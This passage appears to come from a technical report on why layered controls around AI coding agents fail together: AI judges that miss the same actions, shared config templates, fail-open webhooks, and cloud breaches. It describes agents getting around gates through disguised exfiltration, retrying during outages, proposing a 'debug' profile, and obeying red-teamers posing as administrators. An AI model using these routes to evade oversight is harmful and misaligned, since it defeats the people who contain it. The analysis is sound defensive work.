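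The formula gives the average joint miss rate over all the pairs of checks a company might have picked. A particular pair could do better or worse, and might even have no misses in common. A company cannot get its own joint miss rate from the formula, so it has to measure that rate by running both checks on the same cases and counting the cases that both miss.

### Checks that work in different ways

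Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. A case that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method needs its own difficulty function. Call them θA and θB. Then

P(both miss) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If both checks use the same method, the two functions are identical, so the covariance becomes a variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. With different methods, two checks can be less likely to miss the same case than if their failures were independent, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative.

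Suppose 10% of harmful actions are hard for each of two checks to detect, though not necessarily the same 10%, and each check misses a tenth of its hard cases and catches everything else. Either check alone then misses 1% of harmful actions, however much the two sets of hard cases overlap.

| Actions that are hard for both methods | Both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 10% of all harmful actions (the sets are identical) | 1 in 1,000 |
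| 1% of all harmful actions | 1 in 10,000, as independence predicts |
| None | Never |

To avoid missing the same cases, checks have to use methods that differ in how they handle whatever makes a case hard. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, writing the program in Rust instead of Pascal did not help, because the difficulty lay in the geometry. To make the difference more useful, engineers often design each subsystem to work on a different principle. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of aircraft instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical effects.

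A network rule and an AI judge are weak against different actions. Suppose a coding agent disguises a command that sends secrets to an unapproved address. The disguise may fool a judge that reads the command, but a network rule that blocks every unapproved address will still stop it. If the agent instead uploads the secrets to the company's approved code host, the network rule lets them through, but the judge may still notice them in the upload. An action that is hard for both to catch would have to look harmless and use an approved destination.

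### Gates on 1,119 agent actions

Yang's October 2026 study of action gates found that two AI judges missed the same harmful actions nearly five times as often as they would if their misses were independent. A set of rules and a judge missed the same actions about as often as independence would predict.

The full test used 1,119 actions from three collections, of which 560 were labeled as ones to block, 379 as ones to allow and 180 as ones that deserved a warning. The rule layer had 174 text patterns. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each judge saw the proposed action without the human-written description, because the description often revealed the answer. Each gate could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

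Yang expresses the protection from a stack of gates as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would have the same joint miss rate as the real stack. The typical rate g is the geometric mean of the gates' own miss rates, which for two gates is the square root of their product. If n independent layers each miss with probability g, they all miss with probability gⁿ. Setting that equal to the measured joint rate and solving for n gives

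n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so n is about 1.3. The second judge added about a third of what an independent layer would have added. The rule layer and one judge both missed 7 of the 560 harmful actions, and n for that pair is about 2.1. Because this is slightly above 2, the pair missed the same actions a little less often than chance would predict, but the difference means little with only seven joint misses.

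The readings depend on how one counts a request for human review. GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other gate. If review counts as a catch, that judge missed only 1.4% of harmful actions. If it does not, the judge missed 9.8%. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice, each time in favour of the judge that deferred most. The joint rate of 0.052 above counts review as a catch. The stricter count seems the safer one for a company that has no reviewer standing by, or whose reviewers approve almost everything, and it gives these results:

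| Stack | Equivalent independent layers | Harmful actions all gates missed, of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 27 to 53 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 32 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 19 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 7 to 14 |
| Rules and four judges | 2.77 | 2 |

The four judges together were therefore equivalent to fewer independent layers than the rules combined with any one judge. Counting review as a catch changes the ranges for pairs only slightly, to 1.21 to 1.57 for two judges and 1.80 to 2.13 for the rules and a judge. When gates have unequal miss rates, even complete overlap gives a value slightly above 1. For the pairs in the table, this minimum is between 1.01 and 1.17.

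Using a second judge from another company made little difference. Yang added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and tested it on two of the three collections. Its pairings with the other four judges each gave between 1.26 and 1.34 equivalent layers on the strict count. The pairing with the OpenAI judge gave the lowest value, although the two companies have no obvious connection.

A gate's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added to a stack. Yang took each possible stack of three judges, added one more gate, and counted the harmful actions that only the new gate caught. Across the four stacks, the rule layer caught 86 in total and a fourth judge caught 22. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but its total stayed at 86 because the judges already caught nearly everything the new rules did. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns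 missed 86% of harmful actions on its own but still caught nine that three judges had missed.

A team also needs to know which judge it is running. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but in 50 of 112 batches an earlier version, Opus 4.8, supplied the answers. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field in the log. If a service substitutes models this way, a company that pays for two different judges could end up with the same one twice.

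### How far the gate results reach

Yang did not detect a correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but this does not show that there is none. For one pair of rules and judge, the data were consistent with anything from a negative correlation to a strong positive one. No pair met the standard Yang had set in advance for declaring the rules and judge independent.

Confirming a small joint miss rate requires a very large test. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 test cases without a failure, and ten times as many for one in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, to confirm the coding agent's rate of one in 100 million, a company would need about 460 million harmful attempts with none getting past all four layers. The alternative is to assume that the layers fail independently and multiply their miss rates.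 *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* rules that out too for systems that must hardly ever fail, because experiments cannot justify the assumption at such low rates.

The cause of the judges' joint misses is also unclear. Some actions may be harder to judge than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or the judges may have something in common, such as their training data. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the gates outside the pair missed it, and estimated that difficulty could explain 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which gates supplied the score and how Yang counted review. A better measure of difficulty might explain the rest, so the remainder is not evidence of a shared flaw. Yang also found that disguised commands fooled two judges at once less often than plain ones did.

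The choice of a second check depends on why the judges miss the same actions. If they share a flaw from training, a model trained differently should help. If the actions are hard to judge from their text, the second check needs to use other information, such as the destination of the traffic.

Independence also helps little when a gate misses too many harmful actions. One of the three collections covered areas that the default rules were not written for, such as cloud identity and databases. The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in that collection (52.9%). Even if its misses were independent of the judge's, about half of the harmful actions the judge missed would also get past the rules.

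Yang then tested the gates on 558 risky command-line snippets from another research team. Every gate missed more than half of them on the strict count, and when a rule-based gate was paired with a judge, the overlap in their misses was about midway between independence and complete overlap. When cases are too hard for all the gates, their misses start to coincide even if the gates work differently.

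Nobody adapted actions to the gates during the study, but an attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them and then look for wording that the judge accepts.

### One model family in every role

AI models now write software, review it and search it for weaknesses. Ghanem (2026) warns in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that when one family of models does all three, its members may overlook the same flaws. Suppose a coding agent writes an admission rule that is meant to require signed images but checks only a pod's main containers, not the init containers, which Kubernetes runs first. A reviewer based on the same model may miss the omission, and a tester based on it may never try an unsigned init container. The rule would then pass both checks and go live, allowing init containers to run unsigned images.

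Ghanem describes this with the covariance formula from Littlewood and Miller's model. Let b(x) be the probability that the builder leaves a flaw in task x, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses it. The chance that a flaw gets through is then E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t). To measure the effect, a company can compare how often the reviewer misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses similar flaws from elsewhere. Suppose the builder leaves a flaw in 10% of tasks and the reviewer misses 20% of flaws that other people planted. If the two were independent, 2% of tasks would end with an undetected flaw. If the reviewer actually misses 60% of the builder's flaws, the figure is 6%, three times as high, and that ratio measures how strongly the two are coupled.

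Evidence supports parts of this concern. Ron and colleagues showed that different models make the same mistakes when they write a program. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs from nine models, which found that at least 62% were vulnerable and that every model made much the same errors. Among reviewers, Yang's judges missed the same actions, and Yang cites work by Kim and colleagues in which models from different companies agreed in most of the cases where both were wrong. Panickssery and colleagues found that models recognise and favour their own writing when they grade it, which suggests that the problem could be worse when builder and reviewer are the same model.

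Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. This is worrying for anyone who uses one model to check another, though the difficulty of the cases may explain part of the trend. As models stop making easy mistakes, their remaining mistakes will cluster on the hard cases, as happened when the teams in the earlier example improved their checks.

Ghanem presents the claim as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured what happens when one model family builds, defends and attacks the same system. Good evidence does show that AI testers are useful. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 artificial flaws and 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, with no human help. That result shows how well the systems find flaws in general, but not whether they are worse at finding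 the flaws that their own model family tends to write.

Organisational separation may not solve the problem. IEEE 1012, the engineering standard that Ghanem discusses, treats a reviewer as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. Even if they choose different models, both were probably trained on much of the same public code.

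An ordinary program that lists every container in a pod and checks each one for a signature would catch the forgotten init container, whichever model wrote the rule. The program would not help if the company had never decided that init containers need signatures, because the rule would match its specification and pass every check against it. A person who knows what the rule is for might notice the omission, but should look at the rule before seeing the model's verdict because, as Ghanem points out, someone who reads the verdict first is no longer an independent check on it.

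## How can one configuration source disable several layers?

When several layers take their rules from one source, anyone who changes that source changes them all. This links the layers much more directly than a shared task does, though checks that share only a task can still miss the same actions.

In the coding-agent example, the rules for all four layers come from one repository. Suppose the repository holds a short file of values for each workload, and the coding agent's file sets its profile to "restricted". A template turns that word into rules for each layer. The pipeline sends the rules to the cluster's control plane, which stores them and passes them to the four points that enforce them.

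An engineer investigating a failing test changes the profile from "restricted" to "debug" and forgets to change it back. For the debug profile, the template gives the pod a maintenance account's token and lets that account edit objects anywhere in the cluster. It also makes the signature check warn about unsigned images instead of rejecting them, and it allows egress to any address. All four layers are now open, even though the rules are valid and the pipeline applied them correctly.

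The further along this path an error occurs, the less it usually reaches.

| Where the error occurs | Example | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Values file or template | Wrong profile | All four layers |
| Pipeline | Leaves out a folder of rules when it builds a new cluster | Every layer with rules in that folder |
| Control plane | An administrator deletes rules by mistake | Up to four layers |
| Enforcement point | Network software starts on one machine without its rules | The network layer on that machine |

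Several checks could run after the engineer's edit without catching the error. A validator confirms that "debug" is a permitted value. A drift detector, which compares the cluster with the repository, finds that they match. A test that tries to reach forbidden addresses will also pass if it takes its list of addresses from the same template, because the list is empty under the debug profile and the test tries nothing. To catch the error, someone has to record the expected result outside the template, for example in a test that always tries one particular outside address from the agent's pod and fails if the connection opens.

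The control plane stores most admission policies as ordinary cluster objects, which don't exist until someone creates them (Kubernetes, 2026). A cluster that is starting up or recovering from a backup may therefore accept requests before its policies are in place. Kubernetes also doesn't apply these policies to changes in admission settings, because a faulty policy could then block its own repair. As a result, the policies can't prevent their own deletion. Only the permission layer keeps the coding agent from changing the admission rules, and the debug profile has just opened that layer.

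As an experimental remedy, Kubernetes 1.36 lets administrators put admission policies in files on the control-plane server's disk. The server loads these policies before it answers any request, and they can forbid the deletion of other policies. This stops a privileged user from removing the policies through the cluster's interface. It does not help with the forgotten debug profile if the same template and pipeline also write those files.

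The debug profile is a single bad change that a pipeline pushed to every layer. Layers can also share a weakness because many teams copied the same unsafe default, or because the agent or an attacker can write to a file that sets the rules.

### One bad change, pushed everywhere

Google's Service Control program checks whether each request to Google Cloud's interfaces is authorised and within its quota. Each region runs its own copy with its own database, which ought to keep a failure local. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's incident report, explains how the regions failed together. On 29 May 2025 Google added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. The release caused no failures because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the databases,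 which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed on the missing values in every region, restarted and crashed again.

Google had released the code gradually but not the data that made it fail. The code also had no error handling and no switch for turning the feature on one region at a time. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and disabled the faulty check everywhere within 40. In the region us-central1, though, so many copies restarted at once that they overloaded their database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

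The outage also disabled tools that people needed to notice it. Google posted its first public notice about an hour late because its status service was down, and some customers' monitoring also failed because it ran on Google Cloud. Google (2025) listed more than 70 affected cloud products, including identity and access management, logging and monitoring. Machines that were already running stayed up, so an agent on one of them could have kept working while its owners had trouble reading its logs.

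Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many of the world's websites, had a similar outage on 18 November 2025. At 11:05 UTC its engineers changed some database permissions to make access control more precise. According to Cloudflare (2025), one query then began to return duplicate rows, because it was written for users who could see only one of two databases. The query generated a file listing the traits that the company's bot detector uses to tell bots from people. The file normally contained about 60 traits, and the software had reserved memory for 200. The duplicates pushed the file past 200, and the software crashed when that file reached every machine in the network.

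The query ran every five minutes, and at first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each run produced either a good file or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing, which made engineers suspect an attack. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. Cloudflare has since promised to check the files it generates as strictly as user input.

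Two versions of Cloudflare's traffic software were in use that day, and both read the bad file. The newer version returned errors. The older one kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned real people away. If it had defaulted to a high score, those websites would have let every bot in.

Only the older version failed in a second outage, on 5 December. Cloudflare had switched off an internal testing tool through a system that sends settings to its whole network within seconds. The change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed in the older code for years, and customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic had errors for 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). The newer version, written in a different programming language, did not have the bug. Having a second version therefore helped against a bug in one version's code, but not against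 a bad file that both versions had to read.

### When the same fault would let an agent out

In both companies' outages, software that broke mostly failed closed, meaning it blocked requests. Cloudflare's login service, for example, turned users away, and none of them reached an application without authentication. Some of Cloudflare's email protection failed open instead. Mail continued to arrive, but spam detection became less accurate because it had lost a source of information about senders.

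Google and Cloudflare both decided that their systems should fail open more often. Google promised to redesign Service Control so that requests still go through when one of its checks breaks. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that its systems now use the last good configuration where they can. If there is none, each product fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than no service, and the bot detector fails open. Failing open is sensible for a quota check or a bot score, where a few hours without the check do less harm than an outage. In a containment layer, it would let an agent escape during an outage.

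Many Kubernetes admission checks are webhooks, separate programs that the cluster calls before it accepts a change. Administrators can choose what happens when a webhook times out or crashes, as Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains. The cluster rejects the request under the default setting, "Fail", and lets it through if the setting is "Ignore".

Suppose a blank field from the shared template crashes both the coding agent's signature check and its action gate. If both fail closed, the agent can't start a workload or run a command, and the company has a small outage of the kind Google had. If both fail open, unsigned images start and commands run unchecked.

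Teams can still have good reasons to choose "Ignore". Kubernetes warns that if two webhooks check each other's pods and both go down, neither can start again. It recommends "Ignore" for webhooks that modify objects, as long as a separate check validates the final result. It also recommends "Ignore" when first installing such a webhook, so that a mistake does not disrupt the cluster. If a team copies those installation steps for its signature check and never changes the setting, the check will fail open. Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation*, documentation from a company that sells policy software, advises that even validating webhooks should fail open if they cover every kind of object, with monitoring to find whatever got in.

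Monitoring of this sort suits a cluster whose users make honest mistakes, but an agent can send out a password in a second, before anyone reads the alert. It can also keep retrying until the signature check is down. Suppose the check is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. A workload that starts once, at a random moment, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding the check, while an agent that tries every minute will get through during the first outage that lasts longer than a minute. The agent might also be able to cause an outage by submitting enough workloads to make the webhook time out. A reasonable compromise is to have the check fail closed only in the agent's own project area, so that the cluster's essential components can still restart.

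Designers of safety filters for AI models also have to choose whether a filter fails open or closed. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reported that customers received overload errors for just under two hours. If the service had failed open, the models would have stayed available, but all of them would have lost filtering at once.

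Failing closed also carries a risk, because people under pressure look for ways around a control that has stopped their work. Google ended its 2025 outage by bypassing the quota check. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask themselves, including whether anyone had set up tunnels or vendor accounts "just for now" and whether those workarounds had become permanent. If a company's containment layers all fail closed together, its own staff may open several of them to get the agent working again.

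More fundamentally, these settings apply only when a check breaks and the system notices, and the debug profile breaks nothing. A missing value doesn't always cause a crash either. Blank fields made Service Control reject requests, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes the opposite result in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a tool that restricts what programs can read and reach. If a policy listed no allowed domains, versions before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network restrictions. A user could easily have expected an empty list to block all network access. The entry rates the flaw low severity, but a template that accidentally emptied the list would have opened the network layer without producing an error.

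Falling back on the last good configuration has a similar gap, because "good" means only that the software can read it. If a company has just removed an agent's access to a server and the new rules fail to load, the old rules still grant that access.

### Unsafe defaults in many deployments

Many teams install the same software and keep its default settings, so an unsafe default weakens the same layers in each deployment. Because nobody has changed anything, there is no date to trace the problem to and no earlier version to restore, as there would be after a bad change.

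NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the chipmaker's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. It examined agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. The agents it managed to exploit typically had the same four weaknesses, whatever framework their builders had used:

- The agent did not restrict who could give it instructions.
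- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited its egress.
- It could read passwords and keys in plain text.

An attacker can exploit these weaknesses in different layers one after another. NVIDIA's testers often told agents that they were administrators or were debugging them, and the agents regularly complied. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers a direct connection to its machine. From there, an attacker can read any credentials in the agent's environment and use them elsewhere.

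Where egress rules worked, that layer alone forced the testers to do everything through the agent itself, which was noticeably slower and less reliable. They could still often persuade the agent to reveal secrets in the chat, because the egress rules did not cover its replies to users.

Red Hat found comparable gaps in the default settings of Kubernetes clusters. Pods receive account tokens automatically, and the default security profiles are often loose enough to let an agent run any program and delete files. The standard network rules identify destinations by IP address, not name, which works badly for services such as GitHub, whose addresses change often. A precise rule soon blocks traffic that the agent needs, and the easiest fix is to allow a much wider range of addresses. A team that keeps the defaults therefore starts with weaknesses in identity, program execution and network access.

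Both companies promote software that closes these gaps, so they have an interest in emphasising them. But anyone can check a cluster's defaults.

Shared defaults can make the multiplication argument badly wrong even if no two clusters share equipment or staff. Suppose one company in five keeps defaults that leave three layers weak, and the other four have fixed all three. Each layer is then weak in 20% of companies. Multiplying those rates gives 0.8% of companies with all three layers weak, but the true figure is 20%. Real companies will be less uniform, since some fix one default and overlook another. Estimating the overlap would require counts of deployments with each combination of weaknesses. NVIDIA names the weaknesses that recurred but gives no counts, so its findings support the claim that they are common but don't show how often they occur together.

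### Settings that the agent or an attacker can write

Coding agents often read settings from the folder they are working in, so that a team can share the settings along with its code. Anyone who can change the folder can change how the agent behaves.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this kind of flaw in Claude Code, its coding agent. When a user opens a new folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it, but it was processing material from the folder before it asked. In the most direct case, an attacker added a settings file to a repository, and the file contained a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set point. When a developer downloaded the repository to review a proposed change and started Claude Code there, the attacker's command ran before the developer answered the trust question.

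MITRE's public vulnerability record *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a flaw that let project code run before the user accepted the trust prompt. *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes another flaw with the same result, in which the code came from plugins for Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages.

A Claude Code flaw published in March 2026 let one repository setting disable two safeguards that a reviewer would have counted separately. Claude Code has a mode that skips its permission prompts. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), versions before 2.1.53 read the mode from the repository's settings file before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. A malicious repository could therefore select the permissive mode, which suppressed the trust prompt and let the agent take later actions without asking.

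Anthropic fixed the three reported flaws by not reading or running anything from the project's configuration until the user accepts the trust prompt. It advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings as they would treat a request from the internet. However, one click still activates all of a project's settings. The fix protects users who look at those settings first, but users who approve nearly every permission prompt probably don't look very often.

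An agent can also write such files itself. NVIDIA warns that an agent with no command-line tool can still get code to run if it can edit a file that another program later runs, such as the script that runs when a terminal opens. Its testers also had agents edit their own memory and instruction files, which let the testers plant the idea that they were authorised users. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system block writes outside the agent's workspace, that nothing be allowed to execute from that workspace, and that an agent's environment never be able to change its own configuration.

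If the company keeps the values file in a repository that the coding agent edits, the agent can propose the change from "restricted" to "debug" itself, perhaps in the middle of a long and otherwise useful fix for a failing test. A reviewer who approves the fix opens all four layers. The agent may do this without trying to escape, because looser rules may be the quickest way to make the test pass. The earlier estimate that a faulty template is live on one day in 1,000 came from a record of accidents, so it would be a poor guide to how often an agent stuck on a task will propose this change.

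## What do cloud breaches show about shared identities and tools?

A stolen credential can open several layers even when every rule is correct, unlike a faulty template, which opens them by giving them bad rules. The layers check what the credential permits, not who is using it. Many security tools create a similar problem because they run with wide access, and anyone who takes one over gets that access.

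Five cloud incidents between 2019 and 2026 involved shared identities, shared tools, or both. Three were intrusions, and the other two were vulnerabilities that researchers found. In each case it matters whether the layers failed from a common cause or in a cascade. One test is whether the second layer would still have failed if the first had held. If so, the cause was common; otherwise, the failure was a cascade.

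### Capital One: a firewall account that could read customer data

In March 2019 an intruder copied credit card applications that Capital One, a US bank, kept on rented cloud servers. Capital One (2019) estimated that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank had encryption, logs, permissions on its stored data and a firewall that filtered web requests.

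The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) describes how a misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach a bank's server, through which an intruder obtained credentials for an account called "WAF-Role" (for "web application firewall"). That account could list the bank's storage folders, more than 700 of them, and copy data from some.

A firewall has no apparent need to read card applications. The security chief of Amazon Web Services, the bank's cloud provider, wrote that the account's permissions were "likely broader than intended", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. The failure was a cascade in which the network failure gave the intruder a valid identity, and the permission layer then granted the access its rules allowed. If the account's permissions had been narrower, the same firewall mistake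 would have exposed much less.

Encryption did not help, because the access that let the intruder read the data also decrypted it. Encryption would have been a second layer against a thief who stole the disks, but it and permissions were effectively one layer against someone using this account. Capital One had also replaced most Social Security and account numbers with generated substitutes, a method called tokenisation. Recovering the originals took different keys and a different method, and the bank reported that the tokenised data stayed protected. The intruder still got about 140,000 Social Security numbers and a million Canadian insurance numbers, so tokenisation evidently did not cover everything. Even so, this is about as close to a controlled comparison as a breach can offer, because the same records had two protections and only the one that depended on the compromised access failed.

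On 22 March the logs recorded the firewall account listing storage folders, which it never did in normal operation, but nobody acted on them. The bank learned of the breach on 17 July, when a stranger emailed to report leaked data. The bank's regulator, the OCC (2020), later fined it $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. The law firm Willkie (2020) lists an ineffective alert system among the regulator's findings, so the alerting layer was largely missing.

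In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from the Office of Senator Wyden, two senators argued that Amazon shared responsibility because it too had left out a layer by not securing its service against this type of attack. Amazon's security chief had already written, in the letter CRN quoted, that this type of attack was not the main factor. The two positions are compatible, since either an account with narrower permissions or a block on Amazon's side could have stopped the attack.

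The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleges that the Capital One intruder scanned the cloud provider's customers for the same kind of firewall mistake and took data from more than 30 organisations. Scanning makes even rare mistakes dangerous. If only one customer in 1,000 had made this mistake, a scan of 30,000 customers would still have found about 30.

### Storm-0558: one signing key for many organisations

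When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a token and signs it with a secret key. Other services accept the token if the signature matches a key on their list. Anyone who steals the signing key can therefore make tokens for any user the key covers, without knowing a password.

In May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, did this with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

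Two further barriers should have limited what the stolen key could do. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff changed the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and Microsoft stopped changing them entirely after a major outage linked to that process. It also had no automatic alert for old keys.

The key also belonged to the consumer login system and should not have worked for business mail. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up one address listing both systems' valid keys, but it had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds of key apart. Business mail therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, so the group could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

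The faults behind the Microsoft breach were separate and happened to exist at the same time. The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a "cascade of security failures", but this was not a cascade in the stricter engineering sense. The theft did not cause Microsoft to stop changing keys, and neither created the flaw in the token check. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, the flaw would still have been there and could have been exploited with another key.

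The 22 organisations each had their own administrators, passwords and access rules, but the same key got the group past all of them. Multiplying separate estimates of each organisation's risk would have made it seem almost impossible for all 22 to be breached within a few weeks, because that calculation leaves out the common cause.

One defence that did hold was an alert the State Department had written itself, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". It compared the applications opening mailboxes with the usual pattern. A forged token could pass the signature check, but using it still created a log entry, and US government investigators later concluded that the group could not have avoided this. The alert was an independent layer because it did not rely on the token being genuine. This defence was unusual because Microsoft charged extra for the log and few organisations that had it examined it closely.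 It also required the State Department's analysts to take the alert seriously despite earlier false alarms.

Microsoft tested 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key and had confirmed none by the time the review ended. In September 2023 it published a post saying the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a software crash. It soon realised it had found no such file, but did not correct the post until March 2024. Without knowing how the group got the key, nobody can rule out that other keys were taken the same way.

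The review recommends using separate keys for separate customers, so that a stolen key exposes fewer of them, and keeping a record of every token issued. Google keeps such a record where it can, so a forged token with a valid signature still fails because it has no entry in the database. An attacker would have to steal the key and also get past the database check. The check does not work for outside services that rely on the provider's logins.

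The Cyber Safety Review Board also recommends that each provider use the same software library everywhere to check tokens, where Microsoft had used several. This seems to contradict the case for diversity, but whether it is wise depends on how the checks are arranged. If ten services each use a different library, and each library independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one service is open to attack is about 9.6%. With one shared library, the chance is 1%, although a flaw would open all ten services together. If an attacker can choose which service to attack, ten libraries offer more chances of finding a way in.

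If a request has to pass all ten checks in turn, the comparison reverses, because one flaw in a shared library would let the request through every check. Containment layers are arranged this way, so diversity helps them. But a company that gives its agents ten separate routes to the same data should probably use the same well-tested check on every route.

### Entra ID: tokens that skipped the usual controls

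Entra ID is Microsoft's login service for organisations. Each customer has its own tenant, a separate area for its users and settings, and can set Conditional Access rules on when and how people may log in. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to bypass both the separation between tenants and the Conditional Access rules. Microsoft later catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-55241.

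Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Microsoft's own services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act on behalf of users when communicating with one another. This single design choice removed three controls at once: Conditional Access did not apply to the tokens, nobody could revoke one during its 24-hour life, and no log recorded that it had been issued.

The boundary between tenants failed for a different reason. An older Microsoft interface did not properly check which tenant a token came from. Together, the two problems let Mollema use a token from his test tenant to act as any user in another tenant, including its most powerful administrators.

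The requests bypassed Conditional Access, which never malfunctioned. No setting available to customers, including additional rules, would have helped. Of the five cases, this one shows a common cause most clearly, because policy, revocation and the record of tokens would all have been absent even if the tenant boundary had held.

An intruder could have read a tenant's users, settings and device keys without leaving a trace, but changing anything usually created an entry in the audit log. Those entries combined the administrator's login name with the display name of a Microsoft product such as Exchange. A defender who knew about this mismatch could search for it, but to anyone else the entries would have looked like ordinary changes by an administrator.

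There is no known abuse of the flaw. Microsoft found no sign of exploitation in its internal records, but customers cannot verify this because they had no log of reads. Mollema tested the individual steps only in tenants he was allowed to use. He projected from those tests that an attacker could have gathered enough information to enter most of the world's tenants within minutes. He reported the problem on 14 July, and Microsoft had a worldwide fix in place three days later.

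Mollema also thought his token would probably not have worked in Microsoft's separate clouds for national governments, which have their own signing keys, but he had no access to test this. If he is right, the separate keys would have stopped an attack that got past the tenant boundary.

### Ingress-nginx: an admission check that opened a way in

The program ingress-nginx routes outside traffic to the right pods in a Kubernetes cluster. More than 40% of clusters used it when its maintainers announced fixes for five flaws on 24 March 2025. The worst, CVE-2025-1974, was in an admission check that tested new routing rules before they took effect.

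Some of the other flaws let a specially written routing rule expose secrets, but normally only a fairly privileged user could create such a rule. The admission check removed this obstacle because it accepted requests from anything on the pod network without checking who had sent them. By default, the program could also read every password and key stored in the cluster. Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025) warned that anything on the pod network therefore had a good chance of taking over the cluster without credentials.

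*IngressNightmare*, by Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, estimates that about 43% of cloud environments were vulnerable. Wiz also found more than 6,500 clusters whose admission check was open to the public internet. These figures don't measure how many systems were broken into.

This would have been a cascade, because an attacker who took over the check would have gained its permission to read the cluster's secrets, and could then have used those secrets to pass the identity layer as someone else. It was possible because the check did not authenticate its callers and ran with far more access than it needed. The excess access surprised Wiz's researchers. If the check had run as a separate program that could not read secrets, taking it over would have given an attacker much less.

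Wiz recommended adding a network rule that lets only the cluster's control interface reach the check. Such a rule would have stopped an attack from an ordinary pod. In the coding agent's cluster, the agent can reach the check if the company's egress rules limit it to three outside services but leave traffic inside the cluster open.

Both organisations also advised administrators who could not update immediately to switch off the admission check. A cluster could therefore be safer with one layer fewer. The multiplication argument does not allow for this, because it assumes that a new layer can only stop attempts and never help one succeed.

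Suppose three layers together miss one harmful attempt in 10,000, and a fourth would independently stop 90% of those. The expected miss rate falls to one in 100,000. But if a flaw in the fourth layer's own software lets the agent bypass all four layers on one attempt in 1,000, the total miss rate is about one in 990, roughly ten times the rate with three layers.

The maintainers fixed the flaw by removing the risky test from the admission check. Wiz added in November 2025 that maintenance of ingress-nginx would end in March 2026. Any cluster that still runs this powerful component will get no fixes for flaws found after that.

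### Trivy: a security scanner that stole credentials

Many companies scan their software for known vulnerabilities before releasing it. Trivy, a popular open-source scanner from Aqua Security, often runs inside a deployment pipeline through one of two add-ons for GitHub's automation service. On 19 March 2026, attackers compromised the scanner and both add-ons together and used them to steal credentials (Microsoft, 2026).

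Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* records that the attackers replaced the code behind existing version labels, including 76 of the 77 for one add-on and all seven for the other. A company that had deliberately kept using an older version could therefore still have run the malicious code. Choosing a version by the fingerprint of its code, which changes whenever the code does, would have avoided this.

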